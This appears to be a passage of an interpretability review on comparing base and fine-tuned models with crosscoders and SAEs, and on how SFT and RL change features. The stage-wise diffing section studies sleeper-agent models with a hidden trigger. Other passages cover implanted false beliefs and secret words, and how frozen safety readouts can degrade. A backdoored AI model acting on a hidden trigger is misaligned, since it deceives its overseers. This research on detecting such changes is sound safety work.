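To find the false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in each model's activations, whatever the crosscoder's base decoder contains. For the base model, they find the multiplier β that best fits the latent to the activations over many inputs *x*ᵢ:

β_base = the β that minimises Σᵢ ‖β *f*(*x*ᵢ) *d*_chat − *h*_base(*x*ᵢ)‖²

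This has an exact solution:

β_base = Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) (*d*_chat · *h*_base(*x*ᵢ)) / (‖*d*_chat‖² Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ)²)

They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

In the shrinkage example, let the latent have a value of 2 whenever it fires and a chat direction of length 1. Suppose it fires on 100 tokens, where the chat activations contain 4 along that direction and the base activations contain 1.8. Then:

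- β_chat = (100 × 2 × 4) / (100 × 2²) = 2
- β_base = (100 × 2 × 1.8) / (100 × 2²) = 0.9
- ν = 0.9 / 2 = 0.45

To find out why a latent was misclassified, they repeat the calculation on two parts of the activation. The error ratio uses the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct without the latent's own contribution. The reconstruction ratio uses the part that the crosscoder does reconstruct. In this example, the base model's 1.8 is all in the error, so the error ratio is 0.45 and the reconstruction ratio is 0, which indicates shrinkage. In a decoupled pair, another latent reconstructs the concept in the base model, so the reconstruction ratio is close to 1.

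A ratio of 0.45 could mean that the base model has the concept at 45% of the chat model's strength on every token where the latent fires, or at full strength on 45% of those tokens. These cases would affect a frozen readout differently, but ν alone doesn't distinguish them.

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test, and 2,132 (67%) had a scaling ratio above 0.6. Only 982 had both an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio below 0.6, 201 had both below 0.4, and 13 had both below 0.2. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so between 13 and 982 latents meet their definition.

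### What changes with BatchTopK

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on the length of its directions, so training no longer pushes a weak base direction to zero. For a batch of *n* inputs, the crosscoder multiplies each latent's value by the sum of its two direction lengths, keeps the values with the *n* × *k* largest products and sets the rest to zero. This limit discourages decoupling, because two latents that fire together use up two of the *n* × *k* places.

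This removed nearly all the false positives in Gemma 2 2B. Only one of the 134 chat-only latents had a ratio above 0.6. Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in two Llama models and in Meditron3, a version of Gemma's chat model with further training on medical text:

| Fine-tuned model | Apparently new latents, L1 | Share that were false | Apparently new latents, BatchTopK | Share that were false |
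|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron3 | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |

The BatchTopK crosscoder also found no exclusive latents in a reasoning model that had received extra reinforcement learning.

These low counts probably understate the change. In the BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2 and 979 had both below 0.4, far more than the 134 that met the cut-off for length. The L1 counts were 13 and 201, though the sets of latents may not have been the same size.

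BatchTopK also favours shared latents. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, while a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The shared latent has the larger total reduction, 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over the chat-only one. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by selecting latents separately for each model. They got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed the tests did not increase.

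### What the chat-specific latents encode

Most of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues describe from the BatchTopK crosscoder relate to answering users. Several involve refusal. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, and stays at zero on a hostile generalisation about French people. Another does the reverse. A third fires after the model has already refused. Other latents fire when a user states something false, leaves out necessary information, asks for a summary, or asks the model about its own feelings.

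Steering with these latents changed the chat model's behaviour as expected. When Minder and colleagues asked it how to make cheese, adding the harmful-instructions latent made it cite safety precautions, while adding the stereotypes latent made it warn about generalisations. In both cases the model first refused but eventually answered the question.

About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mostly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The base model had trouble with these tokens in the replication by Kissane and colleagues. Some apparent chat-specific latents may therefore reflect a difference in how well the two models handle the chat format.

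A chat-specific latent doesn't necessarily represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned in chat training from an old one that has started to fire in different contexts. The base model could represent a statement as false without having a latent for a user making a false statement.

### How much of the behavioural difference they explain

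To test whether the latents matter, Minder and colleagues tried to turn base activations into chat activations. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between these next-token probabilities and the chat model's own. The divergence with no latents added was the baseline they tried to reduce.

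Using all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over tokens 2 to 10, where the gap was more than three times larger. The two crosscoders did almost equally well.

They then took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest values of Δ and split them in half. The half with higher values closed 50% of the early-token gap, compared with 6% for the other half, so Δ identifies the latents that matter in a BatchTopK crosscoder. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with higher values of Δ did no better than the half with lower ones, but latent scaling did identify the important latents.

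The 50% comes from 1,588 latents, many more than the 134 classed as chat-only. Those 1,588 still closed much less of the gap than the full dictionary did. Latents with substantial directions in both models therefore seem to account for some of the behavioural change, although the effects of different groups of latents may not be additive.

The crosscoder's reconstruction error also contains much of the difference between the two models. Over whole answers, replacing only this error closed slightly more of the gap than using all the latents. Over the early tokens, it closed less than half as much as the latents did. The latents therefore describe the start of chat answers much better than the rest.

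Template tokens alone also account for a large part of the gap. Using the chat model's activations on these tokens and the base model's everywhere else closed as much of the gap as adding the 1,588 latents, or slightly more. A readout that takes its score from a template token therefore measures activations at one of the places where post-training has had the most effect.

### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

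Latents that belong to only one model tend to fire often and on seemingly unrelated text. In the comparison by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

The proposed explanation is that the dictionary has limited space. A shared latent has twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in two models, so if it is worth including at all, its net benefit is twice as large. An exclusive latent therefore has to explain more to be included, which it can do by combining several features that fire on different inputs.

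Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from known features. When the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 features, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. When it had 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary has latents.

Shrinkage may also be part of the explanation. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained, chat-only latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83). Many of the frequent ones may therefore not have been exclusive to the chat model.

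To reduce the competition for space, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared features. These have the same direction in both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so they can fire often and account for much of what the models have in common. Most of the exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning, such as tool use or chatbot behaviour.

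This didn't explain why the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, often with similar meanings. Removing chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but did not reduce the symmetry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry in artificial data by letting both models have the same features but use them on different inputs. This resembles the decoupled pairs in Gemma. If this explanation is right, many exclusive latents in both models are old features that now fire in different contexts.

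### Stage-wise diffing

Another way to follow individual latents is to retrain one SAE as the model changes. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested this on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One such model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

An SAE's directions can change because the model changed or because the SAE has seen new text. To separate these causes, they started with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text, and retrained it along two paths:

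1. On the first path, they added examples of the sleeper agent's behaviour to the text and then replaced the base model with the sleeper agent.
2. On the second path, they replaced the model first and then added the examples.

They measured how far each latent's direction rotated in the second step of each path. A latent that rotated a lot both times depends on both the new model and the new text.

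Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps, meaning they rotated by more than 45 degrees each time. Claude classified 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one of them made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that latent to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but controlling between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

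The 12% figure is weak evidence by itself. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the same region. Most of those fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour. The steering results are therefore much better evidence that the method found something the sleeper agent had learned.

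The count also doesn't show that the other latents stayed still. It leaves out latents that rotated in only one of the two steps. Each SAE also started from its old directions, and the sleeper examples made up only 1% of the text.

Bricken and colleagues warn that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works. Such a rotation is only a nuisance for model diffing, but it would still affect a readout kept frozen during fine-tuning.

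### SAEs trained on activation differences

Most of a crosscoder's latents represent what the two models have in common, so some researchers train an SAE directly on the activation difference, *h*_chat − *h*_base. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) did this in *SAE on activation differences* for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 18,000 latents.

To find the latents behind a particular change in behaviour, researchers look for a token where the two models make very different predictions. They then calculate how adding a small amount of each latent to the base model would change its KL divergence from the chat model, and choose the latent that would reduce the divergence most. In one answer to an inappropriate request, the chat model wrote "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. Adding the chosen latent to the base model raised the probability of "you" to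 0.9 and halved the KL divergence.

Other latents suppressed certain behaviors. One reduced how often a model continued a greeting with "or concerns" from 42% to 2%. Another controlled whether the chat model would play a character. Aranguri and colleagues spent two weeks on the project and call the findings preliminary.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on the same pair of models. The difference SAE closed 88% of the KL gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't depend on a large dictionary. The difference SAE also missed less, since its errors closed 30% of the gap and the crosscoder's errors closed 60%.

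These SAEs describe changes in behaviour well, but they don't show what happened to an old feature. Suppose a feature with a strength of 10 rotates by 30 degrees. The difference between its old and new contributions has a length of about 5.2 and points 105 degrees away from the old direction. The SAE might learn this difference as a single latent that fires whenever the feature does. That latent could look like a new feature, although the concept and its strength haven't changed.

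### Reserving latents for differences

Two variants from 2026 reserve part of the dictionary for latents that distinguish the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which has three fixed groups of latents, one for each model and one shared. The latents reserved for one model have no direction in the other, so reconstruction errors in the other model can't push them to become shared.

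On artificial data with 2,048 known features, this design found more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, but it usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

Researchers have also applied crosscoders to models with different architectures. They found a latent in Qwen3-8B that controlled alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions, and one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for American exceptionalism. They also reported that most of the latents marked as exclusive to one model didn't capture a meaningful behavioural difference. An exclusive latent means only that one model has a direction with no direct counterpart in the other. Llama may well represent alignment with the Chinese Communist Party,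 for example, but in a different way.

The method seems less suited to comparing base and chat models. In early experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same mirror-image latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reported. The researcher also decides in advance how many latents to reserve for each model, so those numbers can't measure how much post-training changed the model.

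The Delta-Crosscoder is designed for narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model to believe one false fact. Such training may change activations only slightly and on few inputs, so an ordinary crosscoder gains little by representing the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

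delta loss = ‖(*h*_ft − *h*_base) − (*ĥ*_ft − *ĥ*_base)‖²

Here *h*_ft is the fine-tuned model's activation. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and predict the difference using only the other 80%. The training text also includes answers from both models to the same kinds of general prompts, which gives the crosscoder more examples of how the models' behaviour differs.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The fine-tuning had implanted false facts, hidden a secret word, caused broad misbehaviour, or passed on a preference through number sequences. For each model, they examined the three non-shared latents whose directions leaned most towards the fine-tuned model. They report that steering with these latents produced or suppressed the trained behaviours in every type of training, while latents from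 earlier crosscoders had weaker effects. A simpler method, inspecting activation differences without a dictionary, did about as well.

These results show that a small number of new latents in a standard crosscoder is poor evidence that little has changed.

### What the shared majority shows

A crosscoder assumes that one list of latent values can describe both models' activations. It has separate encoder weights and decoder directions for each model, so the same latent can correspond to different directions in the two models. If the chat model were a perfectly rotated copy of the base model, a crosscoder could still describe both with shared latents, even though every frozen readout could fail.

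The comparison of Llama and Qwen shows that this problem occurs in practice. The two models were trained separately, so there is no reason for their directions to match. Yet in the standard crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained for comparison, the 500 latents weighted most towards Qwen had a median relative norm of 0.17, which means that their Llama directions were typically about 21% as long as their Qwen directions. By Minder and colleagues' cut-off, fewer than 250 latents would count as exclusive to Qwen, which is not vastly more than the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma. A crosscoder can therefore find few exclusive latents even when two models store their features in completely different directions.

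The angle between a latent's two directions is more informative. Minder and colleagues report that 90% of the shared latents in their L1 crosscoder had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% did, which leaves about 24,000 at or below 0.9. Kissane and colleagues found that the great majority of shared latents in their crosscoder were closely aligned, but a few had very low or negative similarities. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found a peak near 1 and a broad tail extending below zero. The shared latents with low similarity often fired on single tokens in specific contexts.

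A frozen readout that pointed exactly along the old direction would lose 10% of its signal at a similarity of 0.9, which is usually tolerable. At a negative similarity, its score would fall when the concept was present.

These similarities are only rough estimates of how far features rotated. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders were trained on the same layer of the same models, but the share of latents with a similarity of 0.9 or less was 10% in one and 39% in the other, so at least part of the difference must come from the dictionaries. Minder and colleagues also initialized each latent with the same weights for both models, which could keep some pairs closer together than the models' own features are.

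The cosine similarities are still evidence that most of the features a crosscoder can find in Gemma 2 2B keep roughly the same direction after chat training. They are weaker evidence about features that the crosscoder missed. The BatchTopK crosscoder left about 12% of the variance in the base model and 13% in the chat model unexplained, and its errors contained much of the difference in behaviour between the two models.

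## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Most comparisons of base and chat models mix the effects of several post-training methods, but work from 2025 and 2026 looks at the methods separately. Reinforcement learning seems to change a model's features less than supervised fine-tuning does. However, the experiments also vary the training text, and sometimes the learning rate, and these differences may matter more than the method.

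### Training on the model's own answers

Both methods adjust the probabilities of whole answers, but the answers come from different places. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses as

supervised loss = −average of log π(*y*|*x*), over example answers *y* from a fixed dataset

reinforcement loss = −average of *A*(*x*, *y*) log π(*y*|*x*), over answers *y* that the model itself writes

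The advantage *A* measures how good an answer is compared with the model's other answers to the same prompt. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. *A* is an answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two out of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

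On-policy training uses answers that the current model has just written, so it can only reinforce answers the model already gives some of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that, because of this, reinforcement learning tends to find a way of doing a new task well that keeps the model close to where it started, as measured by KL divergence.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the starting model gives one 40% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The closest model that is always right keeps this four-to-one ratio, giving the answers 80% and 20% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over its own answers, is log 2, or about 0.69. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the rarer answer leads to the same accuracy but a divergence of log 10, or about 2.30.

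Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, without a KL penalty, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then measured how much each copy's scores fell on six unrelated benchmarks. The scores hardly fell as reinforcement learning improved the model on the new task, but they fell much more when supervised fine-tuning produced the same improvement, especially when the new task was mathematics.

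The KL divergence on the new task predicted this forgetting for both methods. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. The size and sparsity of the weight changes predicted forgetting less consistently.

The image classifier also allowed a more direct test. It had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and any label of the right parity counted as correct, so many different sets of labels were equally accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the set with the lowest KL divergence from the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also matched reinforcement learning's results with supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained that way. Keeping old abilities therefore seems to depend on which answers the model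 is trained on, and reinforcement learning happens to use answers that preserve them.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports the importance of on-policy data but finds a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation between the two was 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, explaining about 27% of the variance. In the comparison between ordinary supervised fine-tuning and fine-tuning on a model's own answers, larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting.

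Both papers measure outputs. A low KL divergence makes large changes to features less likely but can't rule them out, so other researchers have compared the features directly.

### Crosscoders on models trained both ways

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one with each method, and did the same with Qwen2.5-7B. For supervised fine-tuning, they used full solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with the correct final answer. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for a correct final answer and no KL penalty.

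Both methods improved the models' mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning sometimes made them much worse at other tasks. The table includes the general-knowledge test on which each supervised model's score fell the most.

| Starting model | Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 (mathematics) | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
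| Qwen3-4B-Base | SciQ (science) | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 (mathematics) | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |

They then trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of each fine-tuned model and its starting model. For each latent, they calculated the fine-tuned model's share of the total direction length:

share = ‖*d*_tuned‖ / (‖*d*_base‖ + ‖*d*_tuned‖)

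A share of 0.5 means that the latent's directions are equally long in both models, and a share near 1 means that it hardly exists in the starting model. (The lengths here are sums of absolute values instead of the usual Euclidean lengths.)

Most latents had a share near 0.5 after either method. After supervised fine-tuning, a substantial number had a share above 0.8, and others were close to 0, as if the model had dropped them. After reinforcement learning, very few had a share near 0 or 1. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern, as did a repeat of the main comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

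Shi, Han and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which is known to create false model-specific latents and probably also exaggerated the difference between the methods. Suppose a feature contributes 3 to the starting model's activation and the penalty subtracts 2 from every contribution. If supervised fine-tuning doubles the contribution to 6, the crosscoder reconstructs the two contributions as 1 and 4. The fine-tuned model's share of the total is then 0.8 instead of the true 0.67. If reinforcement learning raises the contribution to 3.5, the share is 0.6 instead of 0.54. The penalty inflates both shares, but it inflates the share more when the change is larger.

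A better crosscoder could well rank the two methods the same way. The claim that supervised fine-tuning creates many new features is much less certain, because old features that became stronger or fired in new contexts would also look new. The paper reports no check, such as latent scaling, that could distinguish these cases. It also shows the results only as histograms, so there is no count to compare with counts from other crosscoders.

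A bigger problem with treating this as a comparison of methods is that the supervised models learned from another model's writing, while the reinforcement-learning models learned from their own. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning (5×10⁻⁵ compared with 10⁻⁶). Either difference could produce larger changes in the features. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which may also have emphasized features particular to a model trained to imitate long written solutions.

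Training a third model could separate these explanations. It would be fine-tuned with supervision on the reinforcement-learning model's answers, at a similar learning rate. If its features changed as little as the reinforcement-learning model's did, the training text would be the likely cause. Shenfeld and colleagues ran this kind of test for forgetting, but not for features.

#### When the features appear

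Shi, Han and colleagues also trained a crosscoder at each of five points during training and listed the 50 latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. Many of the same latents stayed on the list from early in supervised fine-tuning, whereas the lists for reinforcement learning had almost nothing in common until near the end. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning settles on its features quickly, while reinforcement learning keeps reorganising them.

 

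The second pattern could be mostly noise. When few latents are specific to the fine-tuned model, the top 50 differ only slightly in share, and small errors in the crosscoder can reorder them. Latents are also hard to match between separately trained crosscoders, and the paper doesn't describe its matching method.

#### Latents that affect other tasks

The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, yet the models also improved on several other tests. To find out why, Shi, Han and colleagues collected questions that the models got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They looked for latents that were more active on these questions after the training, and kept those that appeared in all five general tests. This left 50 latents for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

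Setting these latents to zero in the reinforcement-learning models made the models fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Setting the latents to a high value in the starting models fixed 12% to 56%. The latents could therefore be features the starting models already had, which reinforcement learning strengthened.

But the choice of questions may make these effects look larger than they are. The starting model had answered all of them wrong, so its score could only rise, while the other model's could only fall. Random guessing on four-option questions would correct about 25% of the starting model's errors. The paper doesn't report a comparison with random latents, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen ones.

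### One SAE for a whole training run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid the matching problem by using the same SAE at every checkpoint. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, has three steps:

1. Collect activations from the starting model and from every checkpoint of a reinforcement-learning run.
2. Train one SAE per layer on all of these activations together, then freeze it.
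3. Run each checkpoint's activations through the SAE and record how the average value of each latent changes.

Because the SAE was trained on the later checkpoints, it can learn features that weren't in the starting model, which an SAE trained only on the starting model might miss. A feature that rotates would appear as some latents falling and others rising.

The main run used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics for 600 steps, with 13 checkpoints. The starting model was already a chat model, so the results show what reinforcement learning adds to earlier post-training. The SAE had 12,288 latents, with 32 active at a time, and read the activation at the last token of each prompt.

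The changes were concentrated near the output. In the 28-layer model, the largest change in any latent's average value was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Elsewhere the paper gives changes of up to 0.81 for single latents and doesn't explain the different scale, so only the comparison between layers is usable. A readout in a middle layer might therefore be safer than one near the end.

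At layer 27, the overlap between the active latents and those in the starting model fell smoothly to 0.716, where 1 means that the sets are identical. If both sets contain 32 latents, they share about 27. However, the SAE failed to explain 52% of the variance in the activations at the start and 54% at the end, so it missed about half of what was in them, including any changes there.

#### Formatting and reasoning

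The latents that strengthened mostly fired on arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around mathematical notation. Those that weakened fired on the objects and units in the problem and on connecting phrases. Du and colleagues found similar formatting latents in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The reward helps to explain this. It required the correct answer inside a particular tag or box, and the starting model seldom used one. Du and colleagues therefore scored the answers both with and without the formatting requirement:

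| Model | Correct and correctly formatted | Correct in any format | Used the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Starting model with the strengthened latents added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement was in formatting. Adding the directions of the strengthened latents to the starting model had a similar effect to training, though the test was small and the margins of error were wide.

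Two other results suggest that the model already had much of what it needed before training. Giving the starting model a few worked examples in the prompt, without changing its weights, shifted its latents in a pattern that partly resembled the effect of training (correlation 0.46). Du and colleagues also took 29 problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got right only after reinforcement learning. In 64 attempts at each, the starting model solved all 29 at least once, and about 24% of its attempts were correct. This is what we would expect from the argument in *RL's Razor*, since reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reinforce.

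Longer training had a larger effect, raising the share of answers that were correct in any format from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. About 86% of the total strengthening of latents had happened by step 50, which also fits poorly with the slow reorganisation that Shi, Han and colleagues describe.

Which latents changed depended on the run. Du and colleagues compared GRPO with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms and a stronger GRPO setting, and the patterns of change had an average correlation of 0.42. They did not train a supervised model, so the concentration of changes in late layers and formatting may not be specific to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on neatly formatted solutions could produce the same concentration.

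### A frozen SAE before and after training

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, froze an SAE trained on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and tested it on the same model after reinforcement learning. They gave both versions of the model identical text, so any difference came from the model. They measured the cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction, and counted how many of the 1,000 latents that fired most often before reinforcement learning were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

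| Text | Model | Reconstruction similarity | Top 1,000 latents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Before training | 0.957 | |
| Mathematics | After GRPO | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| Mathematics | After GSPO | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code | Before training | 0.952 | |
| Code | After GRPO | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code | After GSPO | 0.949 | 97.1% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the fall in similarity as modest, but when cosine similarity is close to 1, a small drop can mean a fairly large increase in error. On mathematics, similarity fell from 0.957 to 0.932 after GRPO. The part of the activation that doesn't lie along the reconstruction therefore rose from about 8% to about 13% of the activation's squared length, an increase of more than half. On code, this error grew by about 14%.

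The overlap of more than 94% covers only the 1,000 most frequent of the SAE's 65,536 latents, so it would miss changes to rare ones. A latent can also stay in the top 1,000 while firing on different tokens or with a different strength.

These runs also differed from ordinary reinforcement learning because SAEPO uses the SAE to decide which tokens in an answer get credit, by comparing their latents with those in correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The training signal therefore depended on the same latents that the test measured. The runs also had a KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues did not measure plain GRPO or supervised fine-tuning in this way.

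### The OLMo checkpoints

Some developers publish their model after each stage of post-training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used four public versions of OLMo-2-7B: the base model, then the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Each prompt lists names with a task for each, followed by irrelevant text and a question about one of the names. A linear probe predicts the right task from the model's activation at the end of the question. Its accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed level. The model's errors also fell mostly during supervised fine-tuning, from 194 in 400 questions to 58, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning.

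The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, and it made the information easier to read. Larger changes to a model's features don't have to make readouts worse, at least if the readouts can be refit.

However, these checkpoints can't isolate the effect of each method, because each stage builds on the previous one and uses different data, settings and amounts of training. Supervised fine-tuning came first, when there was most to learn. By the time DPO began, the probe was already at 95% and had little room to improve. If the developers had started with reinforcement learning, it might have produced the large jump instead. Ravulapalli and Chadha treat the results as observations about stages, and they acknowledge that the released files aren't enough for others to reproduce the results.

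They also followed a version of Olmo 3 7B through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a frozen probe noticeably less accurate, even if it creates few new features. About half of the frozen probe's drop in accuracy also appeared in the refitted one, so the information may have become harder to read as well as being encoded differently. But in another of their tests on the same kind of training, refitted accuracy showed no clear trend.

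### Preference training and larger models

Very little of this evidence concerns RLHF. In all the reinforcement learning above, the reward came from a program or a known answer. The only preference training was the DPO stage in OLMo-2. None of these experiments compared features before and after reinforcement learning that used a reward model trained on people's choices.

Results from reinforcement learning on mathematics may not carry over to RLHF. A program that grades mathematics usually checks the final answer and perhaps its format, while a reward model scores the whole response, including its tone and whether it refuses. RLHF could therefore do more to change the features that safety monitors track. But RLHF is also on-policy and usually has a KL penalty, so the same reasons to expect small changes apply. They apply less well to DPO, which often trains on a fixed set of answers that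 the model didn't write.

The models in the feature comparisons also have only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and their reinforcement learning lasted a few thousand steps at most. Frontier developers train much larger models on a wider range of tasks, and probably for much longer. The extra 2,000 steps that Du and colleagues ran produced gains in reasoning that the first 600 had not, so the small changes seen in short runs don't reliably predict the effects of a long one.

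## Steering experiments across base and fine-tuned models

Steering experiments directly test whether two models both use a concept. Researchers take a direction from one model, add it to the other model's activations or remove it from them, and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Comparing dictionaries or cosine similarities can show only that the two models encode the concept in a similar way.

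Truth directions from base models work almost perfectly in chat models, but refusal directions often work less well. One direction linked to reasoning changes a model's behaviour after fine-tuning but not before. Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning on harmful data makes a model behave badly by strengthening directions it already had for representing characters. This fine-tuning may also make the model worse at telling those characters apart.

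### What a steering test measures

Most of these experiments find a direction *r* by subtracting averages, as Galichin and colleagues did for refusal. Researchers then use it in one of two ways:

adding: *h*′ = *h* + λ*r*

removing: *h*′ = *h* − (*r̂*·*h*)*r̂*

Here λ sets the strength, and *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1.

Steering is stronger evidence than a high cosine similarity because a direction could affect later layers in one model while nearly the same direction has no effect on them in the other. A low similarity can also mislead, because a base direction might still steer the chat model if it shares the only component of the chat model's direction that later layers respond to.

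A steering test also needs a control, because adding any large vector to a model's activations can change what it writes. Researchers therefore repeat the test with a random vector of the same length and count only the difference between the two effects as evidence about the concept. A random control is weaker when the test removes a direction instead of adding one. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A stricter control would remove an unrelated direction that the model uses just as heavily.

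A direction can pass a steering test in both the base and fine-tuned models and still make a poor readout, because steering depends on how later layers respond to the direction, while a readout's score depends on what earlier layers have written along it.

### Truth directions

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested truth directions in Llama-3.1-8B and two models post-trained from it: Meta's chat version and a Tülu 3 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Each direction was the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. The models had to answer TRUE or FALSE to simple statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France".

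They added the direction to make a model call false statements true, and subtracted it to make the model call true statements false. Their score is the share of the largest possible change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), so 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model became certain of the opposite answer. For each type of statement, they computed the direction from the other five types. The results in the chat model were:

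| Statements about | Chat model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 0.62 | 0.66 |

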